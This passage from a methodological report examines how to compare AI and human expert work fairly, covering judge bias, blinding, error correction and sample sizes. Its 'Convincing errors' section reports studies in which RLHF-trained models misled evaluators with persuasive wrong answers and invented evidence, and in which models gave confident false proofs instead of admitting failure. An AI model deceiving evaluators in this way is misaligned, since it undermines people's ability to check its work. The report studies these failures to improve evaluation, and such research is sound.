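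METR avoided these problems by paying its maintainers, telling them about the AI and using private copies of the projects. But its maintainers could then guess which work came from the AI, which Luc's reviewers had no reason to do.

### What a label does to a verdict

Whether deception is worth it depends on how much knowing the source changes judges' verdicts. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that put different labels on the same work. *Human or machine?* (Cao and Zhou, 2026) had 60 master's students in translation rate two Chinese translations, one by a human and one by an AI. Half saw the true labels and half saw them swapped. The average score was 12.35 out of 15 under the AI label and 13.67 under the human label, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations. The students also made more revisions to texts labelled as AI.

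Software reviewers seem to react less consistently. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone and Camporese, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two AI-written patches. Some switched to the other patch when they saw it attributed to a human, but most ignored the attribution. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers saw the same piece of code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, but an engineer could do that and still accept the code.

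Surveys suggest the same, but they measure only what reviewers say they do. Most of the 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, although their technical reasons for stopping a review were much the same for both. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reviewers were reluctant to accept AI code for all eight types of change in the survey, and experienced reviewers did not differ reliably from the rest.

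Several experiments with the general public found little or no effect:

- In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy messages. Attributing a message to an AI or to a human expert made no significant difference to how accurate or persuasive they found it.
- In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, an AI label changed readers' ratings by at most 0.14 standard deviations compared with no label.
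- Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable overall effect on 254 readers of very short stories.

These readers had no professional standard to defend, so the results may not carry over to expert judges. But the effect was also small among researchers in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), where learning that an AI had written an abstract only marginally lowered their confidence that it was acceptable.

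Experts can also trust AI too much. Most physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* followed an AI system's wrong classification of patients, whatever their attitude to AI. The experiment did not present the same classification as a human's, so the physicians might have deferred to a colleague just as readily. None of these studies found that experts rated work more highly because it carried an AI label. The bias is therefore more likely to lower AI's ratings than raise them, but its size varies too much between tasks for organisers to correct for it afterwards.

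### Beliefs that follow from the verdict

Researchers sometimes try to measure bias without labels by asking blinded judges to guess the source and comparing the guesses with the ratings. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) did this with 43 mental health clinicians, who read replies to letters in a Swedish newspaper's advice column. Experts had written some of the replies and a chatbot based on GPT-4 had written the others. The clinicians identified the source correctly 45% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

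| Average rating for scientific quality (out of 5) | AI | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| By actual source | 3.46 | 3.21 |
| By the source the clinician guessed | 2.93 | 3.75 |

Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret the 0.82-point gap in the second row as a bias in favour of experts, but it probably overstates that bias. Clinicians may have guessed that a machine wrote a reply because they found it poor. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) makes this argument about art, where people who love an AI-generated picture tend to think a human made it. The Toronto oncologists, who tended to take the better radiotherapy plan for a human one, may have reasoned in the same way. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) found that 75 lawyers and law students preferred documents they perceived as human-written. It has the same problem if they formed that impression from the text. Researchers can avoid this problem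 by assigning labels at random.

### How often experts can tell

In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians could recognise case reports written by their AI system. Each of 32 clinicians saw five pairs of reports, one generated and one published, and picked the one they thought was generated. Chu and colleagues emphasise that 26 of the 32 were right in at most three of the five pairs. They acknowledge that a clinician guessing at random would do this 81.25% of the time. The expected number from random guessing is therefore also 26 of 32.

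This measure is too coarse to establish that the blinding was perfect, although the result looks that way. If all the clinicians were equally good at the task, the result would fit any accuracy between about 40% and 61%. The total number of right answers out of 160 would have been more informative. Four AI models that judged similar pairs picked the generated report 63.9% of the time on average, so the reports contained some clues.

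The urologists' results depended on which AI had written the abstract. Hack and colleagues took 15 published studies and had three AI models each write a new abstract from the text. The table leaves out the 3% of answers that were "unsure".

| Writer | Judged to be AI | Difference from human abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 37.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 2.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 13.3 points |
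| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 19.2 points |

The urologists could hardly tell Claude's abstracts from human ones, but they had some success with GPT-5.5's. Confident reviewers were no more accurate than hesitant ones. Only one of the eight held a senior post, so more experienced urologists might do better. A blinding test applies only to the model tested, so organisers should repeat it when they change models.

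After learning about the AI, the psychologists who rated exposure hierarchies looked at 18 pairs and correctly picked GPT-5's hierarchy in 17 of 54 attempts, which is worse than chance. Most of the shortfall came from one judge, who was right once in 18. That judge may have been able to tell the two kinds apart but mixed up which was the AI's. Or the judge may simply have kept choosing the lower hierarchy on the screen, which would have scored zero because GPT-5's always appeared at the top. Random ordering would have distinguished between these explanations. In the team's earlier study, which used GPT-4 and a different disorder, judges identified the AI's hierarchies 67% to 94% of the time.

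High detection rates also need careful interpretation. In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, three liver surgeons correctly identified the source of short articles 78.57% of the time. But AI had written ten of the 14 articles, so answering "AI" every time would have been correct 71% of the time.

### How much imperfect blinding matters

A few right guesses do not ruin a comparison. Suppose judges are less likely, by δ percentage points, to accept work that they believe is AI-made. If they believe this about a share $q_S$ of the AI's solutions and a share $q_E$ of the human's, the AI's disadvantage is

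$$\delta\,(q_S - q_E).$$

This example uses an invented δ of 10 points. With open labels, $q_S$ is 1 and $q_E$ is 0, so the AI loses the full 10 points. With the urologists' guesses, it would lose 1.9 points if GPT-5.5 had done the work and 0.2 points if Claude had. The judges also suspect that some of the human work is AI-generated, which lowers the human baseline by 3.8 points.

The formula assumes that a hunch affects the verdict as much as a label does, which probably exaggerates the harm. For most purposes, a masked judge who guesses the source slightly better than chance is good enough, and organisers do not need to deceive anyone. Unaware judges are more useful when the source is easy to recognise and the prejudice is strong. Prejudice may be strong among maintainers who refuse AI code on principle, but they are also the most likely to object to being deceived.

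### Hiding the source without changing the work

Format is the easiest clue to remove. Hack and colleagues gave all the abstracts the same four headings, and Franke Föyen and colleagues removed bullet points from the chatbot's replies. Neither change is likely to have affected the substance.

Length is harder to deal with. Hack and colleagues told the models to write 230 to 250 words, but 35 of the 45 abstracts ran over, and the researchers did not trim them. Trimming would have removed a possible clue, but it would also have hidden a failure to follow instructions, which an editor would care about.

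Errors typical of one source are the hardest clue to deal with, because the judge is there to find them. In the surgical articles, only 46% of the AI's references appeared in PubMed, the main index of medical research, while all of the humans' references did. Deleting every reference list would improve the blinding, but it would also make unsupported articles look as sound as the others. The organisers should leave such errors in, even if they reveal the source.

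An editor could rewrite all the solutions in one style. This suits tasks where only the content matters, such as choosing an antibiotic. But clear writing is part of the quality of a legal memo, and rewriting would make a clear memo and a muddled one more alike. The editor might also correct a mistake or introduce one. To measure the effect of rewriting, organisers could give one group of judges the original versions of some human solutions and another group the rewritten versions.

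An answer to a hard question that arrives within a minute reveals that an AI wrote it. Organisers can hold the answer back until a human would plausibly have finished, which does no harm if they are judging only the answer. Repairnator's developers could not delay their patches, because they counted a patch as a success only if it arrived before the human fix.

A disguise can remove something that users would value or complain about, as when the Cedars-Sinai trial limited its AI to one heartbeat. The organisers should report any such removal next to the acceptance rate.

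### Work that can hardly be judged blind

Some work is done through conversation. Jonathan and colleagues point out that a therapist adjusts an exposure hierarchy from session to session, according to how the patient reacts. Their study gave GPT-5 and the specialists a fixed description of each patient and collected one written answer. The judges could be blind to the source because there was no dialogue, but the test therefore left out much of what a therapist does. Giving judges transcripts would restore some of it, but a long exchange contains many more clues to its source than a list of ten steps. The patient would also usually know who was replying, and might answer differently as a result. Repairnator had a simpler version of this problem when project owners asked for changes and it could not respond.

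In a small field, the judge may recognise the human expert's work. A specialist who knows the thirty other people working on a topic can often tell from the methods whose paper it is, and a paper that resembles nobody's work stands out. Even large conferences with anonymous review have this problem when authors post their papers online. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) therefore uses the posting date to separate papers that were blind in practice from those whose authors a reviewer could have looked up. Judges from a neighbouring field would recognise fewer people but also miss more errors.

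Blinding is hardest when the best judge has already solved the task. For example, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for a leading conference. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both. These reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, already had their own answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the 2026 study.

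Kirgis and colleagues accept that this could have biased the reviews, but they consider ordinary blind review too unreliable to be a better test. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances, but this has little to do with blinding, since developers could register every submission in advance. The stronger argument is that the original authors had spent months on the question and could spot a weak experiment that a hurried reviewer would miss.

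Bias is unlikely to explain both rejections. In Cao and Zhou's experiment, the AI label lowered a translation's score by about 11% of the possible range. On a scale from 1 to 6, that is about half a point, too little to turn a 1 or a 2 into an acceptance, although a judge's attachment to their own method could add to it. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them regardless of who wrote them.

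The missing human baseline is a bigger weakness than the missing blinding. Kirgis and colleagues did not ask another human team to answer the same questions in six days, so it is unclear how strictly the authors would have judged a human team's paper. Adding such a team would also have allowed some blinding, because the authors would have received two unfamiliar papers on their own question without knowing which came from the AI agent. But skilled researchers would have had to spend a week on each question, and their papers might have been easy to distinguish from the agent's.

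## What an acceptance rate measures

Even a perfectly blinded judge accepts some wrong solutions and rejects some right ones. If the judge makes these mistakes more often with one solver's work than with the other's, the acceptance rates can rank the solvers in the wrong order.

Let $q$ be the share of a solver's solutions that are right, $s$ the chance that the judge accepts a right one, and $f$ the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one. The acceptance rate $p$ is then

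$$p = qs + (1-q)f.$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. A human expert who gets 80 of 100 tasks right has an acceptance rate of 78%, and an AI that gets 70 right has 72%. The order is correct, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6, because the judge's errors multiply any difference in accuracy $q$ by $s - f$, the acceptance rate for right solutions minus the rate for wrong ones, here 0.6. If the AI's errors are more convincing than the expert's, so that the judge accepts 60% of them, the AI's acceptance rate rises to 81% and the order is reversed.

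| Solver | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, $q = 0.8$, $f = 0.3$ | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78% |
| AI, $q = 0.7$, $f = 0.3$ | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 72% |
| AI, $q = 0.7$, $f = 0.6$ | 63 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 81% |

The AI's relative acceptance is now 1.04, although it makes 50% more errors than the human. Among accepted solutions, 22% of the AI's are wrong, compared with 8% of the human's. Blinding does not help, because the judge is reacting to the work itself and not to its source.

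The model assumes that each solution is either right or wrong, which is reasonable for a diagnosis that a biopsy can confirm. But for a treatment plan, "right" may mean only what a larger panel would decide with unlimited time, and another panel might decide differently. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limitation of the expert consensus it uses to calibrate AI judges.

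### Correcting for the judge's errors

Anyone who knows $s$ and $f$ can solve the formula for $q$:

$$q = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the AI with convincing errors, it gives (0.81 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.6) = 0.7, the true value. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the correction fails when $s$ equals $f$, because a judge who is as likely to accept a wrong solution as a right one provides no information about $q$. METR's division by its human baseline is the same correction with $s$ set to 0.68 and $f$ to zero.

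The raw acceptance rate can overstate or understate a solver's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, but their arithmetic also applies to people. With $s$ at 0.9 and $f$ at 0.3, the rate is too high for any solver who is right less than 75% of the time and too low for any solver who is right more often.

To estimate $s$ and $f$, organisers can give the judge solutions to tasks with known answers and count how many right and wrong ones the judge accepts. They need to do this separately for each solver. If they measured $f$ only on the human's errors and applied that value, 0.3, to the AI, they would estimate the AI's $q$ as 0.85. The AI would appear to lead by 5 points, up from 3 before the correction, when it is really 10 points behind.

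*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. An AI judge marked answers to biology questions by two AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and an answer key showed which answers were correct. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($s - f$ was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38).

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
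|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Checked sample plus verdicts | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse, and the separate corrections left the result so uncertain that it was useless.

### What known-answer tasks cost

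Separate corrections need many known-answer solutions. If the judge sees $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong solutions from one solver, the formula that Lee and colleagues use gives the variance of the corrected $q$, leaving out the uncertainty in $p$, as

$$\frac{q^2 s(1-s)/m_1 + (1-q)^2 f(1-f)/m_0}{(s-f)^2}.$$

To estimate the human's $q$ in the example to within 5 points, the organisers would need about 560 known-answer solutions, half of them right and half wrong. For the AI with convincing errors they would need about 2,200, because $s - f$ is only 0.3. The correction therefore needs the most data when errors are convincing, which is also when it matters most. Collecting real errors takes further work, since a human who is right 80% of the time has to do about 1,400 tasks to produce 280 wrong solutions.

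The correction can give absurd results when there are too few known answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports an attempt that used three known-wrong items for one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Edwards and colleagues give an example in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

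Planting errors takes less effort than waiting for natural ones. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which researchers inserted common errors, such as omissions and confusions of left and right, into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%, so $f$ for these errors was roughly 0.11 and 0.20. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The AI reviewing systems in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) all did worse on real mistakes in research papers than on planted contradictions. If the same is true of people, tests with planted errors underestimate $f$.

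Organisers can also have a slower, more reliable panel check a random sample of each solver's ordinary work. The last row of the table uses a version of this method called PPI++. It starts from the share of right solutions in the checked sample and adjusts it slightly if the judge's acceptance rate in the sample differs from the rate overall. For example, if the panel finds 72 of 100 sampled solutions right, and the judge accepted 84% of the sample but 81% of all the work, the estimate falls slightly below 72%. PPI++ was the only method in Fiedler's biology example that clearly found the right leader, though it overstated the lead.

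If both solvers did the same tasks, the panel can judge both solutions for a sample of those tasks. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, compared this approach with the correction in a study of how often AI models make unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The study measured how much more often they did so when the user pressed them than when the user neutrally asked them to reconsider. The correction gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. A second rater who judged 300 matched pairs found a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The second estimate is far more precise, but that rater was also an AI, so either figure could be wrong.

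A sensitivity analysis takes even less work. The organisers try a range of plausible values for $f$ and see which ones change the conclusion. In the example, the AI's 81% would mean it was at least as good as the human only if the judge accepted no more than 45% of its wrong solutions.

### Convincing errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that $f$ can depend on the solver. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. Wen and colleagues compared small models, now long out of date, before and after this training. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to test a program. The evaluators did not know which version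 of the model had produced the work.

| Task and source of the reward | $f$ before training | $f$ after training | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

After training, the share of correct answers barely changed, but the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. One wrong program from a trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but that model's wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

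When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the convincing errors came largely from the imperfect reward. A model trained on reliably checked answers may make fewer of them. The evaluators were also hurried and mostly not specialists, and both solvers were AI models. The rises of 18 to 24 points in $f$ are smaller than the 30 points in the example above, but they show that an effect of roughly that size is possible.

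Experts miss many errors in AI output too. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates videos of teaching. Researchers planted errors in its output and asked experts how much they agreed with it. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct output. These rates give an $f$ of about 0.56 and an $s$ of about 0.90, close to the values for the AI with convincing errors.

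The experts caught 51% of the errors where the AI reported something that was not there, but only 40% of those where it missed something. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, also suggests that omissions are particularly hard to spot. A solver that mostly omits things, as the Montreal AI did with narrowed arteries, may therefore have a higher $f$ than one that mostly invents them.

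There are also general reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch. People treat careful presentation as a sign of careful work, and *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that generative AI makes this sign unreliable by producing convincing material with little effort, whether or not it is true. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that a model trained on human approval will keep the errors its human trainers failed to notice, and later reviewers are likely to miss the same ones.

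Other evidence points the opposite way. Experts who graded research-level mathematics in *IMProofBench* (2025) found that when the models of the time could not solve a problem, they almost always gave a convincing but incorrect proof instead of reporting that they were stuck. But 10% of the solutions contained basic misunderstandings that a professional would be unlikely to have, and a judge should be able to reject those solutions easily. Human errors can also be convincing. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports 263 confirmed mistakes in 60 published papers on AI, and the human checkers considered 86 of them substantive.

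*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined whether convincing errors in AI code led to more bug fixes at one company. If reviewers had let through more faulty AI code, its developers should have had to fix more bugs afterwards. They were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week after AI code than after other code, but they were also more likely to add new features. After the researchers adjusted for this higher overall activity, the difference was 0.3 points, well within chance. The data did not show whether a fix concerned the same code, so this is only weak evidence that the reviewers' $f$ was similar for AI code and other code.

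None of these studies had the same experts judge known errors by an AI and by a human specialist without knowing the source. That experiment would directly measure any difference in how often experts accept each source's errors, and organisers of a blind comparison could add a small version of it. Until they do, a narrow AI lead in acceptance rates is weak evidence that the AI is right more often.

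### Good work that breaks with convention

A judge may also reject a correct solution because it is unfamiliar. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared proofs by Anthropic's Claude Opus with human ones and marked 29 as wrong. Two mathematically trained experts checked these and found that three were correct. The AI judge had compared the three with a longer human proof and marked them wrong for omitting the case of a cube, which the statement to be proved did not require.

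The judge classified 371 other proofs as taking a different route from the human one without calling them wrong, so it did not reject originality in general. But unfamiliar work is easier to judge in mathematics, because a reader can check a proof line by line. A physician who sees an unusual drug combination may have only their own training to check it against.

In the model, unfamiliar work lowers $s$. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, but 40% of its right solutions are unconventional and the judge accepts only half of those. With the other values as before, its $s$ falls from 0.9 to 0.74 and its acceptance rate is 72%. That matches the AI that is right only 70% of the time and is below the human's 78%. Even if the judge had no prejudice against unconventional work, a perfect AI could reach only 90%, a relative acceptance of 1.15.

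Known-answer tasks help little with this problem, because when work surpasses current expert opinion, nobody yet has an answer to check it against. Organisers can instead have other experts re-examine the rejections, as the mathematicians did. Rejections are usually fewer than acceptances, and a judge who has to name a specific fault gives the second expert something to check. If the second expert shares the judge's assumptions, only later evidence, such as an experiment or the patient's test results, can show whether the rejection was right.

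Letting the solver explain an unusual choice would raise $s$. It might also raise $f$, since the models that Wen and colleagues trained became more persuasive by arguing better for wrong answers. Organisers who allow explanations should therefore check accepted solutions as well as rejected ones.

An AI that scores below the human baseline may be worse than the experts, or better in ways the judges can't recognise. The judges' reasons for rejection usually help to show which. If they cite missed infections or programs that crash, the AI is worse, but an objection such as "not how we do it here" fits either explanation.

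### Numbers of tasks and judges

When each task goes to only one solver, the number of solutions needed from each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). Detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 80% and 70% takes about 290 solutions per solver. Crayton gets 292 for the mirror-image case of 20% and 30%. Halving the difference, to 80% and 75%, raises the number to about 1,090.

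The judge's errors make these differences in acceptance rates smaller than the differences in quality. The human who is right 80% of the time and the AI that is right 70% of the time have acceptance rates of 78% and 72% when $f$ is 0.3 for both. Detecting that gap takes about 810 solutions from each. The Cedars-Sinai heart trial had enough, with more than 1,700 scans per group, but most of the other studies were far too small.

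A larger sample does not help if $f$ differs between the solvers. When the AI's errors were convincing, its acceptance rate was 81%, three points above the human's. With about 2,800 solutions from each, the organisers would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result favouring the AI, the weaker solver.

If both solvers do the same tasks, only the tasks on which the verdicts differ count towards the comparison. Suppose the judge accepts both solutions on 65% of tasks, neither on 15%, only the human's on 15% and only the AI's on 5%. The acceptance rates are again 80% and 70%, but about 155 tasks are now enough, or 310 solutions instead of 580. Fewer are needed because both solvers tend to get the easy tasks right and the hard ones wrong. If their successes were independent, the organisers would still need nearly 300 tasks.

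When AI systems and human experts do the same tasks, a judge who sees both answers to a task can compare them, and may reject an adequate one because the other is better. Showing the answers weeks apart reduces this risk. Sending them to different judges removes it, but then part of the difference in acceptance rates may come from differences between the judges. Where human experts' time is the main expense, using the same tasks usually saves enough to justify this drawback.

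Several verdicts on one solution are worth less than the same number of verdicts on different solutions. If $k$ judges each assess $n$ solutions and the correlation between their verdicts on a solution is $\rho$, the effective number of verdicts is

$$\frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

For example, if three judges each assess the same 100 solutions and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 verdicts are only as informative as 150 independent ones. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of human ones, with 8,580 ratings of each. If the ratings were independent, the 95% interval for the gap in favor of human reports would be about 1.5 to 4.2 points. The true interval is wider because some reports or cases were rated more than once.

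One remedy is to treat the task as the unit of analysis. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, recalculated a result 10,000 times, each time randomly redrawing whole papers rather than individual comparisons between reviewers. The spread of the results therefore reflected the study's sample of only 82 papers.

Using few judges also limits precision, and adding tasks does not fix this. The disagreement among MYCIN's judges shows how much the result can depend on who is asked. Suppose the AI's shortfall varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average over four judges then has a standard error of 5 points, even if each judge reads a thousand solutions. With 16 judges, the standard error falls to 2.5 points. Organisers who can collect only a fixed number of verdicts should usually recruit more judges and give each one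 fewer solutions, as long as every judge sees work from both solvers.

### Errors of unequal harm

The acceptance rate counts every rejection equally, whether the fault was a clumsy sentence or a fatal dose. Grades for overall quality have a similar weakness, because good style can offset bad content. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports a blinded comparison in which 22 physicians rated AI and human summaries of 100 hospital stays.

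| Average result | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm per error, from 0 to 7 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm per summary, from 0 to 7 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The difference in quality could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers did not clearly prefer either kind of summary. The AI summaries were more concise and coherent, which seems to have made up for their extra errors. A typical AI error was no more harmful than a physician's, but the AI made more errors, so the risk per summary was more than twice as high. The risk was still low in absolute terms, and only one AI summary scored 4 or more for harm.

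The pattern varies between tasks. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* cites a study that found 0.29 clinically significant errors per AI report and 0.10 per original report. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians flagged 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in those by other clinicians. These counts include only the errors that reviewers noticed, so the true numbers are probably higher.

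Organisers can decide before the study which faults count as serious, ask the judge to rate the severity of each fault, and report the rate of serious faults next to the acceptance rate. This adds little work for the judge, but serious faults are rare, so measuring their rate takes large samples. If a solver makes no serious faults in 300 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,700 solutions from each solver, 16 times as many as distinguishing acceptance rates of 80% and 70%.
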